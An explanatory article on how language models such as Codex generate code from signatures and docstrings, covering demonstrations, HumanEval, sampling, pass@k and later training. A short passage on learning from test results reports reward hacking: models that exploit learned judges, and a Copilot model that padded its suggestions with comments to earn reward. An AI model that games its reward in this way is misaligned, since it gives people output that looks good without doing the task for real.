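# Generating code from docstrings and function signatures, and what demonstrations of it show about capability

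## Functions, docstrings and the first demonstrations

Language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can generate code from docstrings and function signatures. A programmer writes the signature, which gives a function's name and inputs, and the docstring, which describes in a sentence or two what the function should do. The model then writes the rest. The American company OpenAI drew wide attention to this task in 2020 and 2021 with a series of demonstrations and with Codex, a model trained on public source code. Viewers saw working programs appear from a line of English. It is harder to judge how much this showed about the model's ability, and people began arguing about it within days of the first demonstration.

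### A function and its parts

Programmers divide software into functions, which are named pieces of code that other code can use. A function takes some input and usually returns a result. For example, `incr_list` takes a list of numbers and returns a list with each number increased by one. It comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python programming problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) released with *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, their paper on Codex.

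The function opens with its signature:

```python
def incr_list(l: list):
```

Here `def` marks the start of a definition, `incr_list` is the function's name, and `l` is the name the code inside will use for the input. `: list` gives the input's type, or kind of data. Python programmers often leave types out, as in `def solution(lst):`, the signature of another HumanEval problem. A reader can't tell from this signature what the function is for.

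A docstring is a description of a function in ordinary language, placed inside the function just under the signature. Programmers write it for other programmers, and it has no effect on what the function computes. The docstring for `incr_list` begins "Return list with elements incremented by 1." It also contains two worked examples, the first of which pairs the input `[1, 2, 3]` with the output `[2, 3, 4]`. The signature, description and examples together form the specification of what the code must do.

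What remains is the body, the part that does the work. Codex produced this one:

```python
    return [i + 1 for i in l]
```

In words: go through the list `l`, call each element `i`, and return a new list made of `i + 1` each time.

Programmers check whether a function body is right with unit tests, which are small programs that run the function on a chosen input and check the output. A test for `incr_list` might run it on `[10, 20]` and check that it returns `[11, 21]`. A body that appended a 1 to the list would fail, but a clumsier five-line body that returned the right list would pass, because the test checks only the output. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem, which are not included in the model's prompt.

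### From the docstring to the body

A language model predicts text. Anne-Laure Le Cunff, quoted in Prototypr's *GPT-3 Design Hype*, said of OpenAI's GPT-3, "you feed it some content, and it guesses what should come next." The model works in tokens, which are short pieces of text or code such as a word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Spaces matter because Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong to a function. Chen and colleagues gave Codex extra tokens for runs of spaces, which reduced the number of tokens needed for the same code by about 30%.

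Given the signature and docstring of `incr_list`, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. `return` would presumably get a high probability. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the function is complete. The loop does not run or check the code.

The model usually picks with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a different function body the next time. One complete answer is called a sample. Chen and colleagues found that a single Codex sample for `incr_list` passes the unit tests with probability 0.9. Codex therefore failed about one time in ten even at adding one to each element of a list, and someone who saw only the line printed above couldn't tell.

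### The demonstrations of 2020 and 2021

At Microsoft's Build developer conference on 20 May 2020, Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, gave a talk about the supercomputer it had built for OpenAI. Halfway through, he brought in Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who showed a language model writing the body of a Python function from the function's name and a short comment. WIRED later described the model as fine-tuned (trained further) by OpenAI on code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. In one of the presenters' own examples, the function had to check whether a piece of text is a palindrome, the same backwards as forwards. In another, the model wrote code to print a receipt, using a function defined earlier on the screen.

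Some people suspected at the time that the examples had been selected. A columnist for VentureBeat (2020) called an earlier part of the talk, in which a Microsoft system answered questions about *Romeo and Juliet* and *Star Trek*, "a staged demo", and added that Microsoft had certainly chosen the examples with care and could pre-record everything that year. The columnist wrote that Altman's part was also a demo and "not terribly practical", but incredible to see. A commenter objected to the code demonstration itself under dmm (2020), *OpenAI code generation breakthrough*, a blog post that welcomed it, saying that OpenAI had found several examples that worked and shown those to the public. The reply was that Altman had a reputation to lose and nothing to gain from showing a dead end. That reply relied on Altman's incentives, and the recording offered little other evidence for either side,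 since viewers cannot see the attempts that a presenter leaves out.

*Fun and Dystopia With AI-Based Code Generation Using GPT-J-6B*, a 2021 blog post by Max Woolf, provides slightly better evidence. Woolf gave the palindrome task to GPT-J, a freely available model, and asked for many answers. (He misspelled "palindrome" in the function's name, which did not seem to matter.) Many of the answers used the standard one-line solution. Others looked right but were wrong. One compared only the first character with the last, so it would accept "abca". Another compared a list with itself, so it would accept anything. Woolf also picked the post's examples by hand, but he said so and published the raw outputs. GPT-J's errors do not count against Altman's demonstration at Build, which used a different model. They do show that a model can produce a correct palindrome function and several broken ones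 from the same short prompt.

The next demonstrations came from outside OpenAI. In the summer of 2020 the company began to let selected people use GPT-3, a general model that it had not specifically trained to write code. In July Sharif Shameem, the founder of a start-up called Debuild, posted a clip of a program he had built on it. He typed a description of a web page, "the google logo, a search box, and 2 lightgrey buttons", along with the buttons' labels. Business Insider reported that the program produced a copy of Google's home page. The result was more striking because he gave only a loose description, without a signature or docstring. Soon afterwards, according to Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*, a round-up of such clips, he had it generating small working applications. But Shameem chose both the description and the clip, and he was building a product on the technique.

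Another clip from that July shows how much processing can happen between a model's output and what a viewer sees. A designer posting as jsngr (2020) had connected GPT-3 to the design program Figma to turn a sentence of English into a finished-looking app screen. In the replies, he wrote that there was "more stuff happening in the plugin logic" than he liked to admit. He explained that GPT-3, after a few examples, wrote a simple text representation of the screen. His own code then translated that into instructions for Figma, arranged the layout, and fetched photographs and icons from online collections.

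GitHub, which Microsoft owns, turned the idea into a product with Copilot, announced on 29 June 2021. Copilot is an assistant that runs on a version of Codex and suggests code in a developer's editor. An example on GitHub's preview page, *Technical Preview*, has the same form as `incr_list` but is in TypeScript. Two comments describe a function that uses a web service to determine whether the sentiment of a text is positive. They are followed by a signature for `isPositive`, which takes text as input and returns true or false. Copilot writes the body, which sends the text to a service and checks whether the returned label is "pos". GitHub chose what to showcase, and the showcase contained errors.

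Unlike the earlier demonstrations, Copilot was available to a small group of testers, who could try it on their own code and so choose their own examples. GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, said that hundreds of developers inside the company used it every day and that the most common reaction was "the head exploding emoji" (Visual Studio Magazine, 2021). Daily use by hundreds of people could be much better evidence of capability than a clip, but an emoji reaction is a poor measure of how well the tool worked, and Friedman was announcing a product he hoped to sell.

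OpenAI held its own demonstration on 10 August 2021, when it presented an improved Codex in a live video and opened it to outside developers. The presenters gave commands in English, and Codex turned them into code that ran immediately. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot AI Improved, Offered as API* (2021) described the session as unrehearsed and listed the results: "Hello World" printed five times, a game in which a man dodges a falling boulder, and an email to the audience with the current price of Bitcoin. When asked to write hello world with empathy, Codex produced the text "Hello world with empathy". OpenAI (2021) wrote in its announcement that Codex could take on essentially any programming task, "though results may vary". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's new Codex neural network writes software in response to text prompts* (2021) described other examples from the company, including a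 graph of peak temperatures in San Francisco and a translation of a program from Python into Ruby.

Nobody can cut the failures out of a live session, but the presenter still chooses the tasks. "Unrehearsed" probably meant that the team did not know how Codex would answer, rather than that it had never tried such tasks. Axios' *OpenAI's Codex turns written language into computer code* (2021) described a separate demonstration for a reporter, in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, had Codex print text and add emotional feeling to it. That task sounds a lot like the hello-world routine.

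The most informative moment came in another private session, for The Verge. Brockman was building a game in which the player moves a human figure, and the figure kept moving off the screen. He typed an instruction to check constantly whether the person was off the page and, if so, to put it back, which worked. The reporter, who was not a programmer, wondered how exact the wording had to be and proposed "Make sure the person can't exit the page." This also kept the figure on the screen, but it flattened the figure, and neither Brockman nor his colleague Wojciech Zaremba could explain why. Brockman needed a few more tries to find a command that avoided this. For once somebody outside OpenAI had chosen the words, and the first attempt went wrong. This is only one case, but a presenter working alone would have had no reason to show a failure of this sort.

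### Three claims a viewer may draw

A person who watched these demonstrations could conclude that the model can write such a program once, that it does so reliably, or that it could do real software work. These conclusions need quite different evidence, but people can easily move from one to the next.

A single genuine output is enough to show that a model can do a task once, even if the presenter picked the example and the model fails on others. But the model must have produced that output itself. In the Figma clip, GPT-3 turned a sentence into a rough text outline of a screen, which is much less than the clip seemed to show. A viewer would also want to know whether the answer was already in the training data.

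In promoting Codex, Brockman told Axios that it was the start of getting a computer to do what you ask "in a capable, reliable way". Showing that a system is reliable requires a set of tasks fixed in advance, a known number of attempts at each, and a record of the failures. Chen and colleagues printed three HumanEval problems, each with a correct solution from Codex. The chance that a single sample passes the unit tests was 0.9 for `incr_list`, 0.17 for a problem about summing certain odd numbers, and 0.005, or about one in 200, for one about unscrambling text. Readers could not tell from the solutions alone that these rates differed so much.

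A live session narrows the range of plausible success rates only somewhat. If a model gets each command right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get ten out of ten in about 35% of sessions. If it gets each right half the time, that happens in about one session in a thousand. Ten successes in a row therefore make a 50% success rate very unlikely but are still quite compatible with a 90% rate. This estimate holds only for commands like the ones the presenter chose. Models of the time did far worse on tasks that other people had chosen. WIRED reported that in one test from May 2021, the best model succeeded 14% of the time on introductory programming problems.

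The claim about real software work goes furthest beyond what the demonstrations showed. In its announcement, OpenAI divided programming into breaking a problem into simpler ones and mapping those to existing code, and said Codex was strongest at the mapping. In the demonstrations, a person did most of the breaking down. Brockman decided that the game needed a figure, then that it should be bigger, then that the arrow keys should move it. The programs were also small and new, whereas working programmers spend much of their time on large programs that other people wrote. Even a perfect score on functions like `incr_list` would not show that a model can work on such programs. Evidence for the claim would have to come from changes to existing software, and from measuring programmers' output when they use such a model for weeks.

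OpenAI withdrew Codex in March 2023, giving its users three days' notice. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, called this a major strategic misstep. The company reused the name in 2025 for the Codex agent, which takes on whole software engineering tasks, several at a time.

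## Generating a function from its signature and docstring

Codex generated functions the way GPT-3 generated paragraphs, by predicting one token at a time. OpenAI changed little besides the training data.

### Learning from public files

In May 2020 OpenAI collected Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub. A repository holds a software project's files, tests and history. Without duplicates and files over a megabyte, the collection was 179 GB. Chen and colleagues then removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters or digits, which left 159 GB. These filters were crude and did not test whether the code worked or whether a docstring matched its function.

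Codex trained on these files for 100 billion tokens. During training, the model predicts the next token in a real file from the tokens before it. The training software then computes a penalty, the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. The loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the true token slightly more probable. The largest Codex had 12 billion parameters. Codex also had extra tokens for runs of spaces, so the same number of training tokens covered about 40% more code.

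Nothing in this exercise singles out docstrings. The model learns to use them because of where programmers put them. In a Python file the body comes after the docstring, so a model that uses the docstring to predict the body gets a lower loss. The opposite direction is harder. Chen and colleagues found that they could not easily get Codex to write a docstring for existing code, and they trained a separate model, Codex-D, on examples rearranged so that the docstring came last. (It picked up some of programmers' habits too. One of its docstrings was "I just found this function online.")

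In *CodeGen*, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022) gave a similar explanation for a family of open models they trained at Salesforce. They called the comments in public code a noisy signal, since many are uninformative, wrong or misplaced, and thought that only a large model with a lot of data could learn from it. Their largest model solved 14.2% of HumanEval problems with a single sample after training on mostly English text, 18.3% after further training on six programming languages, and 29.3% after more training on Python. These results fit the explanation but don't isolate the effect of docstrings, which would require training a model on the same code with the comments removed.

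OpenAI started Codex from models of the GPT-3 family, expecting that a model already trained on English would follow docstrings better. To the team's surprise, these models learned faster but ended up no better than models trained on code from scratch. Chen and colleagues suggested that the Python dataset was so large that the earlier training no longer improved the final result.

An earlier OpenAI study supports this. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much extra Python a model would need to match the benefit of earlier training on text. Where Python was scarce, they could fit the benefit with a simple formula:

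$$D_T = 1.9 \times 10^4 \cdot D_F^{0.18} \cdot N^{0.38}$$

Here $D_T$ is the benefit of earlier training on text, measured in characters of Python, $D_F$ is the amount of Python the model trains on, and $N$ is its parameter count. The exponent on $D_F$ is small, so the benefit grows much more slowly than the data. For a model with 40 million parameters and only 300,000 characters of Python, earlier training on text was worth roughly 1,000 times as much Python as it had. With Codex's numbers (about 159 billion characters and 12 billion parameters), the formula gives a benefit of 13 billion characters, equivalent to 8% more Python. Those numbers are well outside the scarce-data conditions the formula describes, so the 8% is only a rough guide. Hernandez and colleagues found that in small models with plenty of Python, training on text first made the result worse.

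### From probabilities to a function

To test Codex on a HumanEval problem, Chen and colleagues put a header, the signature and the docstring together into a prompt. The model computes a score $z_i$ for each token $i$ that could follow, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) describes the usual method, which includes a setting called the temperature, $T$:

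$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.2 changes them to 0.97, 0.03 and almost 0, so samples will be very similar. At 0.8, the probabilities are 0.65, 0.28 and 0.07, so samples will vary more. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, a temperature of 0.2 worked best when the model generated one sample per problem.

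Chen and colleagues also used nucleus sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, in their case 0.95. In the example, this keeps only the first token at a temperature of 0.2 but all three at 0.8. Nucleus sampling is used to exclude very unlikely tokens. Each has a tiny probability, but there are thousands of them, and a single bad one can break a program.

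Codex also doesn't necessarily stop at the end of a function. Python files usually continue past that point, so Codex continues too, writing another function or some code that uses the first. The software therefore cuts the text off when an unindented line begins with `class`, `def`, `#`, `if` or `print`. Indented lines don't trigger the cutoff, so Codex can still define a helper function inside the one it is writing.

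A HumanEval problem called `is_prime` shows how the pieces fit together. The signature is `def is_prime(n):`, and the docstring asks for true if a number is prime and false otherwise. Seven examples follow, the last of which says that `is_prime(1)` is false. Chen and colleagues printed eight samples from the largest Codex, and three of them had this same body:

```python
    for i in range(2, n):
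        if n % i == 0:
            return False
    return True
```

Codex starts with four spaces, which put the line inside the function. The next token varied across the eight samples, with three using `for`, two `if`, and one each `#`, `def` and `prime`. After `for`, the tokens `i`, `in`, `range` and `(` are highly predictable. The `2` that follows matters more, because every number is divisible by 1, so a loop starting at 1 would reject them all. Codex then writes `, n):`, a new line indented eight spaces that checks whether `i` divides `n` without remainder, and `return False` one level deeper.

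The next run of spaces determines whether the function works. With four spaces, `return True` comes after the loop has tried every divisor. With eight, it would sit inside the loop, and the function would return after trying only 2, accepting 9 as a prime. Codex wrote four spaces, then `return` and `True`, and the stop rule would have cut off whatever came next.

All three samples are wrong anyway. When `n` is 1, the loop never runs and the function returns `True`. Ending on `return n > 1` would have fixed this. The docstring included this case, but Codex had no way to run the example. A fourth sample was the comment `# TODO: implement this function` and a command that does nothing. It fails as an answer but is a reasonable prediction of a public Python file, since programmers often leave such stubs in their code. Codex's training rewarded likely text, which is often but not always correct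 code.

Both samples that began with `if` dealt with small numbers first and passed. Eight samples are too few to say much, but He, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this more systematically in *AdaDec*. They took wrong answers to HumanEval problems from DeepSeek-Coder, a later open model, and marked the token where each answer first departed from correct logic. They found 46 such tokens, 40 of them at the start of a line. They measured the entropy of each prediction, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. The median was 1.26 where errors began, comparable to an even choice among about three tokens, and 0.03 elsewhere. So most of a function is nearly determined once a few decisions have been made. At those decisions, the correct token was commonly ranked second or third. They then built a decoder that pauses when the entropy is high,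 looks ahead from the leading candidates and picks the most promising. It paused at about 7% of tokens and raised single-sample scores by up to 20.9 percentage points.

*Code Is More Than Text* (2026), a study of how to tell when generated code is likely to be wrong, supports the same conclusion. High entropy in the code predicted failure somewhat, but high entropy in the comments did worse than chance.

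### Single-sample scores

Chen and colleagues tested models of many sizes on HumanEval. They scored each model by pass@1, the chance that one sample passes all of a problem's unit tests, averaged over the 164 problems.

| Model | Parameters | Single-sample score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT models before training on code | up to 12 billion | near 0% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% |
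| Codex | 12 million | 2.0% |
| Codex | 85 million | 8.2% |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% |
| Codex | 679 million | 16.2% |
| Codex | 2.5 billion | 21.4% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% |
| Codex-S | 12 billion | 37.7% |

Training data made more difference than size. Code made up only about 8% of the training text of GPT-Neo and GPT-J, and a Codex model with 300 million parameters did slightly better than GPT-J, which had twenty times as many. Size still helped, as going from 300 million to 12 billion parameters a little more than doubled Codex's score. Its loss on unseen Python files fell smoothly, by about 9% for each doubling in size.

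The GPT models' near-zero result on a fixed set of problems contrasts with the clips of 2020. Chen and colleagues also wrote that GPT-3 had managed simple programs from docstrings in their early trials, which was part of why they built Codex. However, the largest GPT model they tested on the fixed set was much smaller than the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

Codex's 28.8% is also an average over problems that vary widely in difficulty, and it depends on unit tests that some wrong answers pass. Chen and colleagues wrote that a strong student who had finished an introductory computer science course should solve a larger share of the problems.

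### Codex-S

Much of the Python on GitHub, such as settings files, scripts and stored data, looks nothing like a HumanEval problem. Chen and colleagues suspected that this mismatch was limiting Codex's performance, so they built an additional training set containing only standalone functions known to work. They trained Codex-S on this set.

About 10,000 of the problems came from programming-contest and interview-practice websites. The problem statement served as the docstring, and the team took the signature and solution from the same sites. The sites often hide their full set of tests, so the team made tests from the examples in the problem statements and extracted more by deliberately submitting incorrect solutions.

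Another 40,000 or so problems came from open-source projects with tests that run automatically whenever someone changes the code. The team ran these tests and recorded each function's inputs and outputs. For example, if a function received `[5, 8, 7, 1]` and returned 12, that pair could serve as a unit test. This could in principle have yielded millions of problems, but many functions don't take an input and return an output, and the team could not save most of the recorded objects for use outside the project. The functions that remained tended to be building blocks of command-line tools. These balanced the puzzles from the contest sites.

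Some of the descriptions were too vague to show what the function should do. To find these, the team had the 12-billion-parameter Codex try each problem 100 times and removed any problem it never solved, as either ambiguous or too hard. They repeated the check to catch functions whose results changed from run to run. Then they trained Codex on the reference solutions, using the signature and docstring as the prompt and computing the loss only on the solution's tokens.

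Training Codex-S took fewer than 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the original training, and raised the single-sample score from 28.8% to 37.7%. Across model sizes, the average gain was 6.5 percentage points. Since the filter kept only problems that Codex could already solve at least once in 100 tries, part of the gain probably came from making an existing ability show up more often, which researchers call elicitation. Chen and colleagues also compared some HumanEval problems to simple interview questions, and Codex-S had trained on thousands of problems from interview-practice sites, so it may also have improved at that kind of exercise more than at programming in general.

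### Filling a gap and following a request

Current models still generate one token at a time, but companies train them in more stages. Codex's main training on code was nearly its last stage. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a middle stage, now common in leading coding models, in which a model trains on hundreds of billions of tokens between general training and final tuning. One example it gives is Qwen3-Coder-Next, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026), this stage included about 600 billion tokens of code arranged by repository, so that the model could learn how files depend on each other. OpenAI only filtered its files, while the Qwen Team also used another model to rewrite web pages about programming into clean text. In one comparison, this rewriting raised the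 score on EvalPlus, a set of short function problems with stricter tests than HumanEval's, from 54.4 to 63.1.

Many of these models also learn to fill in the middle of a file. Codex predicted from left to right, so it could use only the code before the function. But programmers often add a function to a file that already has code further down, and a later line such as `if is_prime(n):` shows how the program will use the result. *Seed-Coder* (2025), a report on another open model, describes the usual training method. Software cuts a file at random into a beginning, a middle and an end, then moves the middle to the last position and puts a special marker before each part. The model still predicts the next token, but it has processed the code on both sides before it reaches the middle.

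GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that general chat models are poor at generating a function from its signature and docstring. They repeat the code before the cursor or write over the code after it. GitHub trained Copilot's newer completion model to fill gaps in code, and also trained it on docstrings paired with their functions. Codex's main training included such pairs only where public files happened to contain them.

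Random cuts often fall in the middle of an expression, where a model can learn little about what a function is for. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models*, therefore removed whole function bodies. They chose functions that were hard enough to be worth learning but that a model had some chance of recovering from the rest of the file, and counted a docstring or a descriptive name as a clue. The model had to produce an explanation and then the body. They added this stage before training two sizes of an open model as coding agents, which read files, run commands and revise their work over many steps. The agents then solved about 3 percentage points more problems from real projects. Agent training alone had also cut the larger model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, from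 37.2 to 24.1. With the extra stage, the score was 35.2.

Codex users had to write the start of a file whose likely continuation was the code they wanted. After instruction training on requests and good responses, a model can instead take a request such as "write a function that checks for primes, and explain it" and write a complete reply. The model also generates a marker that ends the reply, so the software no longer needs Codex's list of stop sequences. The Qwen Team collected such responses and had an agent act as the user, trying the suggested code and commands to see whether they helped the user make progress. The team dropped responses that did not work, and another model compared the rest in pairs for accuracy, usefulness and style.

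### Learning from test results

All the training described so far teaches a model to reproduce examples. GitHub ran into a limit of this approach when it trained a model to suggest a programmer's next edit. Good examples teach the model what a good suggestion looks like, but don't explicitly teach it what makes one bad.

Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and adjusts it according to how they turn out. The Chinese company DeepSeek popularised a simple version, which DeepSeek-AI (2025) described in *DeepSeek-R1*. For each problem the model writes 16 answers. For contest problems, software can compile each program and run it on test cases, and the results determine the reward $r_i$. The training software then compares each answer with the others in its group:

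$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The software makes the tokens of an answer more probable when $A_i$ is positive and less probable when it is negative. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and 4 of the 16 answers pass. Then $A_i$ is +1.73 for each of the four and −0.58 for each of the other twelve. If all 16 pass or all fail, there is no difference to learn from, so the problems should be neither too easy nor too hard.

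This method would give the `is_prime` loop that accepts 1 no reward, provided one of the tests tried the number 1. Ordinary training makes such code more likely, because it looks just like code that people write. Codex-S's training also used tests, but only to choose problems, and the model then learned from other people's solutions. Rewarding a model for passing tests is still current practice. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports training a model with 16 attempts at each of 64 problems per step. Software compiled and ran each program, then gave it a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less.

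Most programming tasks lack the good tests that contest problems come with. The Qwen Team had models write candidate tests for tasks such as using a library or handling a file format, and kept the tests that independently written solutions agreed on most. This takes little effort, but if most of the solutions share a mistake, the tests will count it as correct. Models also learn to get the reward without solving the task, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek avoided using a learned judge to score reasoning tasks because models tended to exploit it. GitHub's early attempts at reinforcement learning produced a Copilot model that padded its suggestions with comments, so the company had to penalise unnecessary comments.

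### Reasoning and running the code

Codex had to commit to the first token of `is_prime` without any plan. A reasoning model first writes text for its own use, in which it can work out an approach, consider the input 1 and change course. It generates this text token by token, just as it generates the answer, and every later prediction depends on it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a first version of its R1 model, without human examples of reasoning. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in a marked section before the answer. During training, the model's responses grew longer, and it began to check its steps and try alternatives.

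One result in *Code Is More Than Text* suggests why planning helps so much. Qwen3-14B, an open model, solved 54% of the problems in MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. When the researchers gave it a correct solution in pseudocode, an outline of the steps in near-ordinary language, it solved 98%. It could write nearly all of the functions once it had the method. But correct pseudocode gives away much of the answer, so a model's own plan can't be expected to help as much.

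*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares OpenAI's models on simulated contests from the website Codeforces. GPT-4o, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, reached the 11th percentile of human competitors. The reasoning model o1 reached the 89th percentile, and an early version of its successor, o3, reached the 99.8th. Both o1 and o3 also had more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o, so the gain isn't due to the written reasoning alone.

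OpenAI also trained o1 to run code while working on its answer. This changes the mechanism more than reasoning does, because text from outside the model, the program's output or error message, now enters the sequence the model predicts from. For `is_prime`, running the docstring's seven examples would have exposed the mistake. When it was hard to tell whether an answer was right, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both programs on small random inputs, and compared the results. OpenAI's researchers had earlier designed checks like this by hand for a contest version of o1, whereas o3 learned them through reinforcement learning.

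Training data has changed accordingly. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), on another open model, describes training on full records of edits, commands and test outcomes, so that the model learns to edit, run and test code rather than only produce a finished answer. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) instead rewards a model for predicting exactly what a program will print. A model that does this well can check its code to some extent without running it.

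By 2026, writing short functions was no longer much of a test. Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 86.6 on EvalPlus, and *Code Is More Than Text* describes HumanEval as close to saturated, meaning that strong code models solve nearly all of it. Single-sample scores also no longer measure the same thing for every model. Codex scored 28.8% by writing each answer in one pass with no chance to revise, while a single sample from o1 or o3 can include several drafts, test runs and corrections before the final answer.

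## Drawing several answers and choosing one

Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems when it had one try at each. When Chen and colleagues gave the same model 100 tries per problem and counted a problem as solved if any try passed, the figure rose to about 72%. A presenter who shows the best of several tries therefore gives an impression closer to 72%, even though a user who accepts the first suggestion gets something closer to 28.8%.

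### Estimating success over several tries

The usual score for repeated tries is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples passes all of a problem's unit tests, averaged over the problems. If one sample passes with probability $p$ and the samples are independent, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. For one problem, therefore,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The difficulty is that nobody knows $p$. One could draw exactly $k$ samples per problem and record whether any passed, but this is noisy, since each problem contributes only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues instead drew $n = 200$ samples per problem and counted the number $c$ that passed. They then worked out how often a random choice of $k$ from those 200 would include a correct one. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ samples from $n$, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only failures, so the estimate is

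$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. Any $k$ of the $n$ samples are themselves $k$ independent draws from the model, so they all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The fraction in the formula is the share of such groups that fail, and its average must also be $(1-p)^k$. Chen and colleagues prove the same thing with algebra, by averaging the fraction over every possible value of $c$. The proof rests on an identity:

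$$\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{k} = \binom{n}{k}\binom{n-k}{c}$$

The fraction times the chance of exactly $c$ successes in $n$ draws equals $(1-p)^k$ times the chance of exactly $c$ successes in $n-k$ draws. The chances for $n-k$ draws add up to 1 over all values of $c$, so the sum over $c$ is $(1-p)^k$.

Suppose a model writes five answers, A to E, and only A passes. Six of the ten possible pairs leave out A, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 6/10 = 0.40. Putting the observed success rate, 1/5, into the first formula gives 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which is too low because it amounts to drawing from the five answers with replacement. One time in five, the second draw is the same answer as the first. If that answer failed, the second draw fails too, whereas a real second try would produce a new sample that might pass.

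The figure 0.36 is exactly right if $p$ is 0.2, but one success in five doesn't establish that $p$ is 0.2. If it is, some sets of five will contain no successes and others will contain two or three. Averaged over all such sets, the unbiased formula gives 0.36 and the shortcut gives 0.328. Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut stays too low even when $n$ is more than five times $k$. The shortcut's estimate also rises as $n$ grows, so a laboratory using it could raise its score by drawing more samples from an unchanged model.

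### What a hundred tries added

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 300 million | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| Codex, 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| Codex, 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

Chen and colleagues give two figures for the largest Codex at 100 tries, 72.3% in their results table and 70.2% in the abstract. The difference is only three or four problems out of 164.

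GPT-J solved about as many problems with 100 tries at each as the largest Codex model did with one. Someone who saw only the working programs from each model could easily conclude that the two were equally good.

The gains are also much smaller than the average success rate would suggest. If the largest Codex had the same 0.288 chance of solving every problem, ten tries would have solved about 97% of them, but they solved 46.8%. Extra tries add little on problems that Codex nearly always or almost never solves, and HumanEval contains both kinds. The score for ten tries therefore depends on how the success rate varies between problems, as well as on its average.

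The best temperature also changes with the number of tries. For the 679-million-parameter Codex, it rose from 0.2 for one try to 0.8 for 100. Higher temperatures produce more varied samples, which are more likely to include a correct one, and pass@k doesn't penalise the bad ones. So a user who wants one dependable answer needs different settings from those that produce the best single example from many tries.

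### Choosing without the answer key

Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise the correct sample. On HumanEval, hidden unit tests do this, but a programmer waiting for a suggestion usually has no such tests. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for a way to choose a sample using only the model. They averaged the log probabilities the model gave to the tokens in each sample and picked the sample with the highest average.

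Ranking answers by the mean log-probability of their tokens can give a different order from ranking them by the sum. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a mean log-probability of −0.16 and a sum of −0.33. An answer of ten tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a better mean, −0.11, but a worse sum, −1.05. Choosing by the sum favours short answers, including unfinished stubs, which may be why it could do slightly worse than choosing at random. The team also tried picking the code from which Codex-D, their docstring-writing model, was most likely to reproduce the original docstring. That beat choosing at random but not choosing by the mean log-probability.

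Codex-S, the version with extra training on standalone functions, generated 100 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.8. A randomly chosen sample passed 32.2% of the time. Choosing the sample with the highest mean log-probability solved 44.5% of problems, and using the unit tests to choose solved 77.5%. Compared with random choice, choosing by log-probability therefore gave only about a quarter of the improvement that the unit tests gave.

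Codex-S solved 59.5% of the problems when the tests were used to choose among ten samples. Ten samples and a very good way of choosing did better than a hundred and a mediocre one. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but this helps only if a correct one is chosen. If the choice is random, the chance of ending up with a correct answer is the same for a hundred samples as for one.

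A few tests can be enough to pick out a correct program from many samples. On introductory problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises and contest problems, a single Codex sample was correct 4.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per problem and kept those that passed the three examples in the problem statement. A single sample from those kept was correct 22.8% of the time, close to the 25.0% of problems for which at least one of the 1,000 samples was correct.

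Newer models have the same difficulty. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues, 2026) had a model make many attempts to reconstruct the source code of each of a set of small compiled programs. For 92.7% of the programs, at least one of 100 candidates was correct. The best selection method that did not run the code, essentially the mean log-probability ranking used with Codex, picked a correct candidate for 73.3% of the programs, compared with about 68% for a random pick. More sampling would hardly have helped, because the share of programs with a correct candidate had levelled off by 60 to 80 samples.

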